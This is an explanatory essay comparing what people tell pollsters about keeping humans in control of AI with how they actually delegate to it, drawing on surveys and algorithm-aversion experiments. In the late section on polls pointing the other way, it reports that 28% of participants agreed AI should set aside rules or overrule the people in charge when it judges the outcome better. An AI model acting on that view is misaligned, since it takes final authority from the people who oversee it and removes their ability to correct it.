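# What people say about human control of AI and what they hand over to it

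## What is being compared, and what it means to accept an arrangement

Evidence about how much control over artificial intelligence (AI) people want to keep comes from what they tell pollsters and researchers, and from what they do when they use an AI system and can check its work, overrule it or let it run. The two suggest different answers. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that in the summer of 2026, 27% of US adults used AI every day, while fewer than one in ten would let it make the final decision on hiring, loans or parole without human supervision. Pew Research Center (2026) also found that about a quarter of Americans used chatbots daily.

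Whether these facts contradict each other matters for a prediction. Over the coming decades societies may settle into some standing division of decisions between people and AI systems, one that holds for a long time and costs a great deal to reverse. Call that a *lasting arrangement*. Anyone who wants to forecast what people would accept in one has to decide how much weight to give the poll answer and how much to give the daily habit. (What *ought* to settle such an arrangement is a separate question.)

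### The basic terms

A *stated preference* is what a person says they want or would do. A *revealed preference* is what a person's actual choices suggest they want, given the options and trade-offs they faced.

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compare written instructions with recorded choices as ways to convey what a person wants to an *AI agent*, an AI system with tools that let it take actions. In their experiment, 267 US adults chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an agent that would choose among new lotteries for them. One agent received only the instructions, and another received only the record of the 13 choices. The participants then made the new choices themselves. The agent with the record matched 74% of those choices, and the agent with the instructions matched 71%. Two recorded choices were enough to equal the accuracy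 of the instructions. Most of the gap came from people's trouble putting what they wanted into words, since instructions written by an AI did about as well as the recorded choices. Participants picked the more accurate agent about half the time, roughly what chance would produce.

Choices did slightly better than words in a setting where both concerned the same kind of lottery. In evidence about human control of AI, words and choices rarely match that closely in subject.

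The phrase "given the options and costs they faced" matters in the definition of revealed preference because people's behaviour doesn't always show what they want. Someone who leaves a factory setting switched on may like it, or may never have opened the menu. An employee who uses an AI tool because the job requires it mostly shows that they want to keep the job. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference purely by choice, without reference to mental states, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists have largely not followed that proposal.

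Much of the evidence about what people do comes from questionnaires. In Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026), more than a quarter of Americans said they had acted on an AI answer without checking it in the past week. This is a report of behaviour rather than a wish, so it could in principle be checked against a log. But it depends on people remembering accurately and answering honestly, as does the 27% figure for daily use.

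The remaining terms describe the roles of people and AI systems in decisions. *Delegation* means letting an AI system make or carry out a decision, with or without later review. *Human oversight* is any arrangement in which a person can review, correct or stop what the system does. *Final authority* is the power to make or overrule the decision that takes effect. *Reliance* is how far a person's decision follows the system's advice or output.

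People often confuse handing over work, giving up step-by-step checking, and handing over final authority. Suppose an AI system helps a bank officer decide on loans. It gathers the applicant's payslips, pulls the credit record, works out how much of the applicant's income goes to existing debts, and drafts a decision. For the first month the officer checks every step, but after that the officer reads only the last page before signing or refusing. The system now does nearly all the work and nobody checks each step, but the officer still has final authority because no money leaves the bank without the officer's signature. Final authority would pass to the system if the bank let it release the money itself and nobody could reverse the result. If the system instead decides at once but a human can overturn its decision on appeal, people still hold final authority, though they exercise it only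 in the cases that somebody appeals.

Reliance is a separate matter. An officer who signs 400 out of 400 recommendations may be rubber-stamping them, or the recommendations may all be good. To find out, one would have to slip in some bad ones and see whether the officer refuses them. An officer who never refuses anything still has final authority as defined here, though some readers may find that authority weak. The definition is still useful because the officer could start using the power to refuse after a scandal, which would be impossible if the bank had abolished it.

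Ordinary people make the same distinction without prompting. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 US adults with AI experience about 45 possible uses of AI agents, from booking travel to managing money. The researchers distinguish how much of the task the AI carries out, how involved the person stays, how much the AI leads, and who has authority over the important steps. One participant wanted an agent to find free appointment times but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Of 2,156 usable written answers, 48% described the AI carrying out a task on its own, 66% described it assisting or collaborating, and about 26% described both. The question went only to respondents who already wanted some AI involvement, so the answers show how those people would like to delegate but give little evidence of how many people would.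 Wheeler and colleagues also warn that these preferences may change once people experience real errors and benefits.

The applicant in the loan example has no authority under any version. The Rutgers question puts the respondent in a position close to the applicant's, whereas daily use of a chatbot puts the same respondent in the loan officer's position.

### When words and conduct concern the same thing

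Social psychologists encountered a version of this puzzle long before AI. *From Attitudes to Behaviour* (Armitage and Christian, 2003) describes a 1934 study in which Richard LaPiere toured the United States with a young Chinese couple at a time of strong anti-Chinese feeling. They visited 250 establishments, and only one refused them service. LaPiere later wrote to the same places to ask whether they would take Chinese guests. Of the 128 that replied, 118 said no.

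Questionnaires can still predict behaviour when their questions match it closely. Ajzen and Fishbein (1977), in *Attitude-Behavior Relations*, argued that an attitude predicts a behaviour best when both concern the same action, target (what the action is directed at), context and time. Later writers call this the *compatibility principle*. They reviewed the existing studies and found strong links between attitude and behaviour only where at least the action and the target matched. LaPiere's letter differed from the encounter at the desk in both target and context, because it named a whole category of people, while the clerk faced two particular travellers, in person, with LaPiere beside them.

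*Construct-irrelevant item attributes* (Widhiarso, Steyer and Perossa, 2025) gives a plainer example. Agreeing with "I support organ donation" is a poor guide to whether someone will register as a donor this year, and agreeing with "I intend to register as an organ donor this year" is a much better one. In one study that Armitage and Christian cite, use of the pill barely correlated with general attitudes to contraception (0.08, where 1 would be a perfect match) but correlated at 0.57 with a more specific attitude.

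Users of AI agents routinely make a choice that can be compared with the parole question. Before changing files on someone's computer, an agent shows a *permission prompt*, a request to approve one particular action, and the user tells it to go ahead and stop asking.

| Element | Poll question on parole | Letting an agent edit files |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Approving or rejecting a rule about who decides | Waiving approval of each edit |
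| Target | A prisoner's release | The user's own files |
| Context | A public institution with power over someone else | A private task, often with a backup copy |
| Time | No particular date | Now, for this task |

Nothing matches. A person can say no to the first and yes to the second without any inconsistency, and a single rule could even produce both answers: let software act where I can see the result and undo it. (A wrongly refused parole costs somebody months that nobody can give back.)

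The table leaves out another mismatch, which is who acts. Widhiarso and colleagues distinguish questions about what a respondent *would* do from questions about what someone *should* do, and the second kind mostly captures opinion. The parole item is a "should" question. Almost nobody who answers it will sit on a parole board, so it doesn't correspond to any choice in their daily lives. The corresponding behavior would be political, such as voting on a law that lets software decide parole or donating to the campaign against it. *Attitude theory and measurement in implementation science* makes the same point about medicine, where views on health care policy do not predict whether a person gets a flu vaccination.

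People can still contradict themselves. If a user says on Monday, "I'll approve every edit the agent makes to this project this week", and switches the approval prompts off on Tuesday, their conduct contradicts what they said. Such cases are worth looking for. The compatibility principle would be too convenient if people used it to explain away every gap between words and conduct.

The evidence for the principle is mixed. In eight studies where researchers deliberately varied the match, specific attitudes predicted behaviour better than general ones, according to a 1995 review that Armitage and Christian cite. White, Starfelt Sutton and Zhao (2023) ran a broader test in *Charitable donations and the theory of planned behaviour*, pooling 117 samples on giving blood, organs, time and money. They expected stronger links in studies that had specified the behaviour closely. In those studies, the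 link between attitude and intention was weaker (0.46 against 0.56), and the link between intention and later behaviour was somewhat stronger, but the second difference could have been due to chance. The test was loose because they had to leave out context, which few of the studies had specified, and they took "target" to mean the person acting. In research on health behaviour, *Progress on theory of planned behavior research* describes the matching of measures as a prominent factor that meta-analyses have yet to test. The principle is therefore a good reason to stop calling the parole answer and the file edits contradictory, but a less reliable guide to how much a better-matched question would improve a forecast.

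White and colleagues found that intentions correlated with behaviour at 0.53 when researchers followed up within about two months, and at 0.33 when they waited longer. Their longest follow-up was two years, but a lasting arrangement runs for decades and covers many decisions at once, so neither the parole question nor the permission prompt matches it well. The parole question is closer in subject, because it concerns who may hold power over other people's lives, while the permission prompt is closer in that the user makes a real choice and has to live with the result.

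### Four senses of acceptance

A person might accept an arrangement by choosing it, using it, not resisting it, or endorsing it after living with it. Much of the apparent disagreement between polls and usage records comes from mixing up these meanings.

*Choosing* requires an alternative. If a lender offers applicants either an automated decision or a human officer, at similar prices and speeds, the share who pick each one is evidence of choice. So is a referendum. An observer needs to know what else was on offer. If the automated decision takes ten minutes and the human one takes two weeks, applicants' choices reflect their patience as well as their views of machines.

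*Using* is easier to observe but less informative. Logs can record how many people run an agent, how often, and with which permissions, but not whether those people had an alternative. Katherine Ognyanova, a coauthor of the Rutgers survey, says that people adopt AI because it is "useful, convenient or expected of us", and only the first two reasons look much like a preference.

*Not resisting* means putting up with an arrangement. Its signs are few appeals, few opt-outs, no strikes or lawsuits, and no successful campaign for repeal. This lack of resistance is evidence of acceptance only where people knew about the arrangement and had a practical way to object. For example, an applicant who never learns that software refused the loan can't object to its use.

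*Endorsing afterwards* can only be measured among people who have experienced the arrangement. The weak test is to ask them in a survey whether they would keep it, ideally with answers from before it was introduced for comparison. A stronger test is to give them a real chance to leave and count how many stay.

These senses differ partly in how much effort they demand. *Attitudes and Defaults Save Lives and Protect the Environment Jointly and Compensatorily* ranks four responses to organ donation this way. The lowest is never sending back the card for opting out, followed by approving of donation on a questionnaire, consenting when the law forces a decision, and sending in a donor card that nobody required. Each step takes more effort than the last, so it is evidence of a stronger commitment. The same ranking works for an AI agent's default permissions. A person can leave them alone, tell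 a pollster that they seem fine, pick them on a setup screen that demands an answer, or go into the settings unasked to switch them on. A questionnaire answer ranks above leaving a default in place because actions are stronger evidence than words only when they take some effort, and leaving a default in place takes almost none.

### Three possible answers

Suppose banks start offering automated loan decisions with no human appeal. If what people say in polls predicts their response better than how they already use AI, those who object in polls will avoid these loans, complain about them and vote against them, however much AI they use for email. If their existing use is the better predictor, the objections will fade once the automated loan is cheaper and faster, and the poll answers will seem in hindsight to have reflected unfamiliarity.

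The third possibility is that usage records predict what people will choose and use, while poll answers predict what they will resist or vote for. The same person might take the ten-minute loan in March and vote in November for a law that guarantees a human appeal. On this view, which predictor is better depends on which kind of acceptance is meant. The view is wrong if poll answers predict votes and resistance no better than usage records do, or if people's stated objections predict their purchases as well as their past purchases do.

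## Polls on who should make the final decision

In polls from 2025 and 2026, most people would let AI help with at least some decisions, but very few would let it make the final decision on something that seriously affects a person's life. They are much more willing to hand over their own errands. A few well-known polls seem to show the opposite, that the public is ready to give algorithms seats in parliament, but much of the difference comes from what the pollsters asked.

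### Decisions that institutions make about people

Rutgers surveyed 5,154 US adults online between July 5 and August 1, 2026, about AI's role in five decisions: hiring, loans, college admission, parole and priority for a medical procedure. Depending on the decision, between 45% and 54% said AI should play no part. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision, while more would let it assist a human who decides (34% for hiring and 26% for parole). For hiring, these two groups together make up less than half of respondents.

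Meanwhile, the share of adults who had used at least one major AI tool rose from 50% in November 2024 to 72%. If familiarity were making people less likely to refuse, some sign of it might show by now. In an earlier wave of the same survey, 7% to 9% of New Jersey residents would have given AI the final decision on the same five matters, according to Rutgers' *Report Finds Broad Adoption of AI in New Jersey*. The comparison is loose because it is between one state and the whole country, but it shows no sign that people have become more willing to let AI decide.

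Rutgers used a nonprobability sample, meaning people didn't all have a known chance of selection. The researchers set quotas and reweighted the answers to match the population on age, education, region and several other traits, but these adjustments can't correct for whatever makes a person answer online surveys. People who answer them are presumably more at ease with technology than average, so the survey may understate resistance to AI.

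European answers follow a similar pattern. *European Tech Insights 2024*, a survey by Spain's IE University, asked people in ten countries whether they were comfortable with AI making six kinds of public decision. Respondents could accept full automation, accept AI with some human supervision, or oppose it.

| Decision | Fully automatic | With some human supervision | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting job seekers to openings | 24.5% | 54.4% | 21.1% |
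| Optimizing city traffic | 22.8% | 54.6% | 22.6% |
| Processing tax returns | 16.2% | 48.7% | 35.1% |
| Setting welfare eligibility and amounts | 12.4% | 46.2% | 41.4% |
| Assessing eligibility for a visa | 9.8% | 39.6% | 50.6% |
| Determining eligibility for parole | 7.9% | 28.1% | 64.0% |

In every row, more people accept supervised AI than full automation, by a little over two to one for job matching and about four to one for visas. Opposition is three times as high for keeping somebody in prison as for suggesting a vacancy. On parole, 28% of Europeans would accept supervised AI and 26% of Americans would accept AI assistance. These shares are close even though the polls used different questionnaires in different years.

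Opinions differed widely between countries. In the UK, 79.5% opposed any use of AI in parole decisions and only 1.6% accepted full automation. In Romania, 55.8% accepted AI in some form, though most of them also wanted supervision.

IE University didn't define "some human supervision", so respondents may have pictured anything from an official who reads every file to an engineer who checks a dashboard once a week. In the same survey, 86.5% wanted governments to get citizens' approval before using AI for these services. That would give citizens a say in whether governments adopt a system, which is different from having a human check each case.

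The stakes of a decision don't fully explain whether people object to AI making it. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed a probability sample of 1,397 US adults by random telephone dialling in March 2026, with a margin of error of 3.3 percentage points. Eighty percent of respondents would be unwilling to take a job where an AI program was their direct supervisor and assigned their tasks and schedules, and 15% would be willing. Fewer people, 51%, opposed the military's use of AI to select targets, and 36% were in favour, even though a targeting mistake can do far more harm than a bad shift schedule.

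The difference may arise because the AI supervisor would set respondents' own schedules. It may also come from the form of the questions. Interviewers asked respondents whether they would personally work under an AI, but asked whether they supported or opposed the military policy. "Using AI to select targets" also leaves room for an officer who approves each strike, while an AI supervisor suggests that the AI is in charge.

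### When the AI is supposed to be more accurate

People might refuse only because they doubt that AI is good enough. If so, fewer should refuse as the systems improve. Several pollsters have tried to remove that doubt by telling respondents to assume the AI is competent.

Quinnipiac pollsters asked people what they would rely on to read medical scans if an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human. Of those asked, 81% chose a combination of AI and a human, 14% chose a human only, and 3% chose AI only. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, sees the result as a sign of the low trust in AI found throughout the poll.

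A less gloomy reading is that people who chose the combination may have expected it to be more accurate than the AI alone. They could believe the premise and still expect this, because two readers can catch each other's mistakes. The question also didn't attach a longer wait or a higher bill to the combination. Only the 14% who wanted no AI clearly gave up accuracy. Overall, 95% wanted a human involved and 84% wanted AI involved. And because the question was about whose *information* to rely on, people could choose the combination without having a view on who should prevail when the doctor and the software disagree. The result is good evidence that people want a human present, but weak evidence about who they think should have final authority.

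IE University's *European Tech Insights 2025* (2025) found that 90% of Europeans surveyed preferred an imperfect human boss to a flawless AI. It is hard to know what respondents took "flawless" to cover. Employees may want to ask for an exception or change a manager's mind, and an AI that never makes an error might seem harder to persuade. But the result at least suggests that people want something from a boss besides correct decisions.

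The Collective Intelligence Project asked about final decisions most directly in Global Dialogues, its series of international surveys of public views on AI. The ninth round, in 2026, had 1,103 participants in 69 countries. Asked to assume that AI decides more accurately than humans, 70.6% still said it should never set a criminal sentence, and 65.8% said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under. At least 45% of every demographic group agreed that humans should decide because humans are affected and the AI is not, an objection that lower error rates would not answer.

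The Collective Intelligence Project recruits participants online and warns against treating its results as a nationally representative poll. Its participants skew young (67% were under 35), urban and digitally active. If anything, this makes their refusals more striking, since such people might be expected to welcome AI. But participants give up nothing by saying "never" to a hypothetical, and few of them can have pictured in detail a court that sentences more accurately than today's.

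### A person's own tasks

People are more willing to hand over control when asked about AI agents that handle their own affairs, though the headlines don't always show it. Cawley's *Brits still aren't comfortable handing over too much control to AI* (2026) reported on a survey of UK adults by the polling firm Censuswide. According to a Ukrainian summary, InternetUA's *84% британців не готові передавати ШІ-агентам значний контроль* (2026), 84% of the 2,000 respondents would give AI agents only moderate, low or no access to their lives.

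That figure bundles together very different people. Thirty-four percent would hand over no control at all. Another 27% favoured an agent that prepares an action and waits for approval, and 23% would let agents do routine tasks while keeping permission for the more important steps. Those shares add up to exactly 84%, so the headline seems to count among the reluctant half the sample that would happily use an agent on supervised terms. At most 16% remain who might want more autonomy than that, close to the 14% of UK consumers who were comfortable with fully autonomous AI in EY's *UK embraces AI at scale* (2026). (Few people anywhere have much practice: in an international survey by EY (2026), 10% said they had used an AI agent to buy something.)

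The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that about eight in ten participants in the sixth round of the Global Dialogues preferred agents that ask before acting in high-stakes settings, such as handling money or suggesting medical actions, even if that made the agents slower. The project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* says the round took place in August 2025 with 1,032 people. Participants stated this preference without experiencing the delay, but their answers are still better evidence than answers to a question that mentions no drawback.

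The most detailed results come from Wheeler and colleagues, who asked each participant about nine concrete tasks, one from each of nine areas of life. For each task, participants said how much of it they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it. Of the 2,601 answers, 16.0% were "none", 17.7% "a little", 25.6% "a moderate amount", 25.8% "a lot" and 15.0% "the entire amount". About four in ten answers therefore favoured giving the AI a lot of the task or all of it.

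Answers varied widely by area. People gave the AI everything in 25.3% of answers about communication tasks and 21.1% of those about travel. For mental health and emotional support, the figure was 10.0%, and 31.8% of answers were for no AI at all. For personal finance, both "none" and "the entire amount" were more common than average. So stakes seem to matter for a person's own tasks as well, though emotional support and booking a flight also differ in other ways.

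Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want AI to do much of the work while they keep some involvement, oversight or final authority. Their evidence is strong for involvement. Participants trusted a team of human and AI (3.43 on a five-point scale) about as much as a human worker (3.41), and trusted an AI agent alone less (3.02). Most of the written answers also asked for assistance or collaboration.

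There is less evidence that people want final authority. Only 8.8% of written answers explicitly kept a right to review, approve or override. Others may have expected to decide without saying so, since someone who asks for a report presumably plans to read it and then decide what to do. Still, eight in ten chose permission-seeking agents when the Collective Intelligence Project offered that option. Stakes account for some of the gap, because Wheeler and colleagues included tasks as harmless as finding a recipe. The rest may mean that people readily endorse a right of approval when somebody suggests it but don't think of it much otherwise. The difference matters for forecasting behaviour, because software doesn't always offer the choice so plainly.

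### Polls that point the other way

A 2021 survey asked 2,769 people in 11 countries how they would feel about reducing the number of national parliamentarians and giving those seats to an AI with access to their data, according to NBC Washington. In China, 75% of respondents supported the idea, while 60% of Americans opposed it. IE University's *1 in 2 Europeans want to replace national MPs with robots* reports that 51% of Europeans were in favor. Support was 31% in the UK. Among Europeans aged 25 to 34, it passed 60%, according to The Next Web's *Majority of Europeans would replace government with AI*.

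The question combines two proposals, cutting the number of politicians and giving some seats to an AI, so anyone who wants fewer politicians has a reason to say yes, whatever they think of algorithms. Saying yes also doesn't necessarily mean giving an AI final authority, since human members might outvote it, but it does mean giving it a share of that authority in the body that makes the laws. The wording can explain part of the 51%, but probably not all of it.

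In two other IE University surveys, a smaller share of respondents, between a fifth and a quarter, were willing to hand political choices to a machine. In 2019, one in four Europeans would have preferred AI to make important decisions about running their country, according to IE University's *One in four Europeans favor Artificial Intelligence making policy decisions over politicians*. The 2024 survey described an app that uses data on a person's political opinions to suggest candidates, and asked whether respondents would trust it to vote for them. Overall, 21.2% said yes, with 34.8% of those aged 18 to 24 and 8.8% of those over 65 agreeing. The two questions are too different to show a trend.

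Results also depend on which answers people can choose. In 2021, a third of Europeans preferred an algorithm to a human civil servant for deciding welfare payments or work visas. In the 2024 survey, where people could also choose AI under human supervision, only 12.4% wanted full automation for welfare and 9.8% for visas. The samples and years differ, so the comparison isn't a clean test. The most likely explanation is that many people who prefer an algorithm to an official would prefer a supervised algorithm to either.

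In the Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues survey, 36.6% of participants in the ninth round agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives, close to the 38% who agreed in the sixth round. But when participants chose among several ways of settling community decisions, only 3.7% preferred to leave them to an AI.

Part of the explanation is that many people have little trust in elected representatives, so AI compares well with them. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI*, 58% of people trusted AI chatbots more than elected representatives. When asked about community decisions, only 8.4% chose to hand them to another person. The most popular answer, at 49.7%, was an AI that helps them understand the issues while they decide for themselves. More participants also chose AI help than human help in every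 civic area the survey covered, including how to spend local taxes (47.8% to 28.0%). These results suggest that many people think well of AI as an adviser, think poorly of politicians, and want to make the decisions themselves.

Two results fit that account less well. A third of the ninth-round participants (33.0%) would rather have an AI apply existing rules and reach an answer quickly than sit through a longer in-person meeting. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* also reports that 28% of participants in the 2025 rounds agreed that AI should set aside existing rules, or overrule the people in charge, when it concludes that the result would be better. People tend to agree with questionnaire statements, which probably inflates the number, but this statement is about as direct an endorsement of AI authority over humans as a pollster could write.

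### Heavy users and non-users

If using AI made people more willing to be governed by it, heavy users' views should already differ from non-users', and their general outlook on AI does. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed a probability panel of 1,320 US adults in June and July 2026. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), groups the answers by how often people had used AI in the past month. Among non-users, 54% expected AI's impact on the country over the next ten years to be negative, compared with 29% of heavy users.

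Similar majorities of all three groups said the government had done too little to regulate AI: 71% of non-users, 70% of light users and 63% of heavy users. The eight-point gap between non-users and heavy users could easily be chance, since the sample included only 253 non-users, although the spring wave showed a gap in the same direction (67% against 60%). Heavy users were also less likely than non-users to say the government had done *too much* (6% against 13%). These answers show that people can use AI often and still want outside control of it, though wanting regulation isn't the same as wanting a human to make the final decision.

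Rutgers similarly found that 48% of daily users were worried about AI, compared with half of all adults. Some of this use is involuntary, since 31% of employed adults said their job requires it. Daily users also don't seem to know more about AI. Although 82% of them said they understood the basics, they averaged 49% correct on a test of 12 statements about AI, compared with 48% for everyone.

Age is a rougher proxy for familiarity with AI, which tends to be higher among younger people. In the British survey, 47% of people aged 55 and over would give an agent no control over their lives, while 20% of those aged 25 to 34 were comfortable giving it a high level of control. The pattern was reversed for military targeting. Quinnipiac found that Americans born from 1997 to 2008 opposed using AI for this purpose by 69% to 24%, whereas those born from 1928 to 1945 narrowly supported it. Younger people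 thus appear more willing to hand over their own affairs to AI, but not military targeting.

Experience using AI for a particular task may matter more than experience with AI in general. After adjusting for trust and other factors, Wheeler and colleagues found that people who had already used AI for a task wanted it to do somewhat more of that task than people who hadn't, by about 0.16 points on a scale from 0 to 4. How often they used chatbots overall made no clear difference. All participants had some experience with AI, and more than half used it at least daily, so the study can't compare users with non-users. It also doesn't show whether trying AI on a task makes people want to delegate more of it, or whether people who already want to delegate a task are more likely to try AI on it.

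## Experiments on choosing between human and algorithmic judgment

Unlike poll respondents, who lose nothing by turning down a hypothetical AI, participants in several well-known experiments earn a smaller bonus if they pass over the more accurate forecast. On average, people in such experiments lean slightly towards human judgment. Their preferences vary widely in both directions, depending partly on what they have seen the algorithm do and how much of the decision they have to hand over.

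*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) traces the argument behind these experiments to 1954, when the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 forecasting studies, on subjects from academic performance to parole violations, and showed that algorithms had outperformed human judges. An algorithm here is any fixed rule for turning information into a forecast, such as a formula that weights exam marks and interview scores. A 2000 review of 136 studies found that algorithms outperformed people by about 10% on average. People often kept relying on human judges anyway, and for decades the explanations for this were mostly anecdotal.

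### Betting on a model after seeing it err

In the first of their five studies, Dietvorst and colleagues had 361 people in a university laboratory play a business school admissions officer. Participants saw a few facts about each past student, such as test scores, essay quality and work experience, and forecast the student's percentile rank among classmates. The researchers had also built a statistical model that forecast each student's percentile from the same kinds of facts.

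The session had two stages. In the practice stage, a quarter of the participants made 15 forecasts and learned the true result after each one. Another quarter saw the model's forecasts for 15 students, also with the true results. A third quarter did both, so they could compare their own errors with the model's, and the rest had no practice. In the paid stage, everyone chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would count for all ten new students. They earned a dollar for each counted forecast within five percentile points of the true result. They could not switch partway through or adjust the model's forecasts, which some later experiments allowed.

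People who had watched the model perform were less likely to bet on it. The model forecast better than they did but still made large errors. During practice it missed by 23 percentile points on average, while participants who made forecasts alongside it missed by 27. On the paid forecasts, the model would have earned $1.78 and the participants' own forecasts $1.38, which means the model came within five points about 18% of the time and the participants about 14%. Participants who had skipped practice guessed that the model would come that close 47% of the time.

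Given that expectation, some loss of confidence in the model was reasonable. But people's confidence in themselves didn't reliably fall after they saw themselves make larger errors, which is harder to defend. Dietvorst and colleagues called the pattern *algorithm aversion*. The term now covers any preference for a human's judgment over an algorithm's, including when the algorithm is at least as accurate.

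The effect also appeared in a different task, ranking US states by their number of departing airline passengers, where participants' errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. It appeared again when the alternative to the model was another participant's forecasts instead of one's own. Across the five studies, 741 people saw both the model and a human perform, and 83% of them saw the model do better. As a group, the 741 were still among the least likely to choose the model.

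The effect is easy to exaggerate. One study of the airline task had 1,036 online participants, many of whom thought the model was more likely than they were to get a rank exactly right. Of these, 63% bet on the model if they hadn't seen it perform, and 55% did if they had. Choosing badly also cost little, about 40 cents on average in the first study.

The finding gives reason to doubt that acceptance measured early would hold in a lasting arrangement. People would see many errors over decades, and their enthusiasm from before the first one might fade. Dietvorst and colleagues expect people to be more willing to rely on an algorithm when they don't see its errors or the algorithm itself, as when a doctor uses software that the patient never sees.

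### Revising an estimate after advice

Four years later, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) reported an apparently opposite result in *Algorithm appreciation*. They thought other researchers had misread the earlier paper, which was about the effect of seeing an algorithm err, as proof that people distrust algorithms in general. So they studied how people use an algorithm's advice before seeing it succeed or fail.

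In their first experiment, 202 participants looked at a photograph of a person and guessed the person's weight. Everyone then received the same advice, 163 pounds, and guessed again. The researchers told some participants that the number came from an algorithm and others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm only averaged earlier guesses. The person weighed 164 pounds, so the advice was off by only one pound.

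*Weight on advice* is the share of the distance to the advice that a person covers between the first guess and the second:

weight on advice = (second guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

Weight on advice measures how far people move from their first guess toward the advice they receive, from 0 if they ignore it to 1 if they adopt it outright. Logg and colleagues found an average weight of 0.45 when the advice was labeled as coming from an algorithm and 0.30 when it was labeled as coming from other people. If someone first guesses 143 pounds and the advice is 163, a weight of 0.45 moves the guess to 152 and a weight of 0.30 moves it to 149, a difference of three pounds.

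They named the pattern *algorithm appreciation*, which means preferring or following an algorithm's judgment over a human's. It held for forecasts of songs' chart positions (0.37 against 0.21) and even for guesses about whether one stranger would find another attractive (0.38 against 0.26). The team also asked 119 academic researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, with a chance at a $100 bonus for accuracy. On average, the researchers wrongly predicted that people would favor human judgment over the algorithm's.

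Even so, participants in these experiments mostly kept their own opinions. In a further experiment with 671 people, Logg and colleagues told one group that the advice came from a single randomly chosen person and another that an algorithm had combined 314 people's guesses. To be as accurate as possible, participants should have moved halfway from their own estimate to the single person's, or all the way to the algorithm's. They moved 24% of the way toward the person's estimate and 34% of the way toward the algorithm's. They therefore relied more on the algorithm than on the person, but fell further short of the ideal with the algorithm.

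Professionals gave advice less weight than the public did. Logg and colleagues compared 70 people who worked in US national security and regularly made forecasts in their jobs with 301 members of the public. Both groups made four estimates, including the chance that Britain would start the formal process of leaving the EU by a certain date. The professionals heavily discounted all advice, whatever its label, so their forecasts were less accurate than the public's when the advice was labeled as coming from an algorithm. The two groups differed in more than expertise (67 of the 70 professionals were men), but the result suggests a problem with giving experts the final decision over an accurate system, because they may be especially likely to disregard its advice.

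### How one person could produce both results

Suppose a woman takes part in both experiments. In the first, she moves her estimate nine pounds towards an algorithm's advice, where she would have moved it six towards a stranger's. In the second, she watches a model misjudge 15 students, often badly, then has to base all her paid forecasts on either the model or her own judgment, and chooses her own. A psychologist would record appreciation of algorithms in the first experiment and aversion to them in the second, but she hasn't changed her mind. She trusts an algorithm more than a stranger, but less than herself once she has seen it fail.

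Logg and colleagues tested one part of this account by reusing the airline task from the earlier study without showing past performance. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose to base their bonus on the model, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own estimate. People's attachment to their own judgment therefore lowered the model's share by 22 percentage points, but most people still chose it. This makes visible error the likelier reason that people abandoned the model in the 2015 studies. Self-regard can't fully explain that result, since people also abandoned the model in favour of another participant.

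Betting also makes people choose one judgment outright, while advice lets them adjust their own estimate partway toward it. But a forced choice alone doesn't seem to make people averse to algorithms. In one experiment by Logg and colleagues, 39 of 52 people chose to see an algorithm's advice rather than another participant's.

But those 52 people were choosing an adviser, and they still made the final estimate themselves. Weight on advice measures how much people rely on advice when they keep the final decision. In the 2015 design, participants who chose the model let it determine all their paid forecasts. Someone could give advice a high weight and still tell Rutgers' interviewers that AI should assist with hiring while a human decides.

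### How large the average preference is

In 2025 three teams published meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments into one estimate. All three teams report an effect size, *d*, which is the average response to the AI minus the average response to the human, divided by the spread of the responses. A negative *d* means people favour the human.

The number is easier to grasp as a probability. Draw one answer at random from people who judged the AI and one from people who judged the human. If both sets of answers follow bell curves of equal width, the chance that the AI got the higher score is

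Φ(d/√2)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. For *d* = −0.50, dividing by √2 gives −0.354, and 36% of the curve lies below that point. A *d* of zero gives 50%.

Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, combined 442 effects from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They argue that people consider whether AI is more capable than humans at making a decision and whether the decision calls for treating somebody as an individual. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) gives the examples of stock forecasts, where people readily turn to AI, and skin cancer, where patients often prefer a doctor even when the AI is more accurate. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, combined 440 effects from 76,142 participants. Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, combined 287 effects from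 more than 119,000 participants.

| Meta-analysis | Experiments included | d | Chance that the AI scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | AI seen as more capable, personal treatment unnecessary | 0.27 | 58% |
| Qin and colleagues | All other cases | −0.50 | 36% |
| Zehnle and colleagues | All | −0.21 | 44% |
| Li and colleagues | All | −0.15 | 46% |

An overall figure of 44% or 46% and the small share of poll respondents who would let AI make final decisions measure different things, which is why they seem hard to reconcile. Suppose people rate loan officers and loan software on a seven-point scale, and everyone rates the software one point below the officer. If some people rate generously and others harshly, so that the ratings have a standard deviation of two points, *d* is only −0.50, even though everyone would choose the officer. A small effect size is therefore not evidence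 that a poll majority is shallow.

Averages are also a poor guide to any particular experiment, because its conditions matter far more than the overall lean. In *Descriptive Statistics*, the analysis output that Zehnle and colleagues published alongside their paper, the range in which 95% of new experiments should fall runs from −1.20 to 0.78, or from about 20% to 71% in probabilities.

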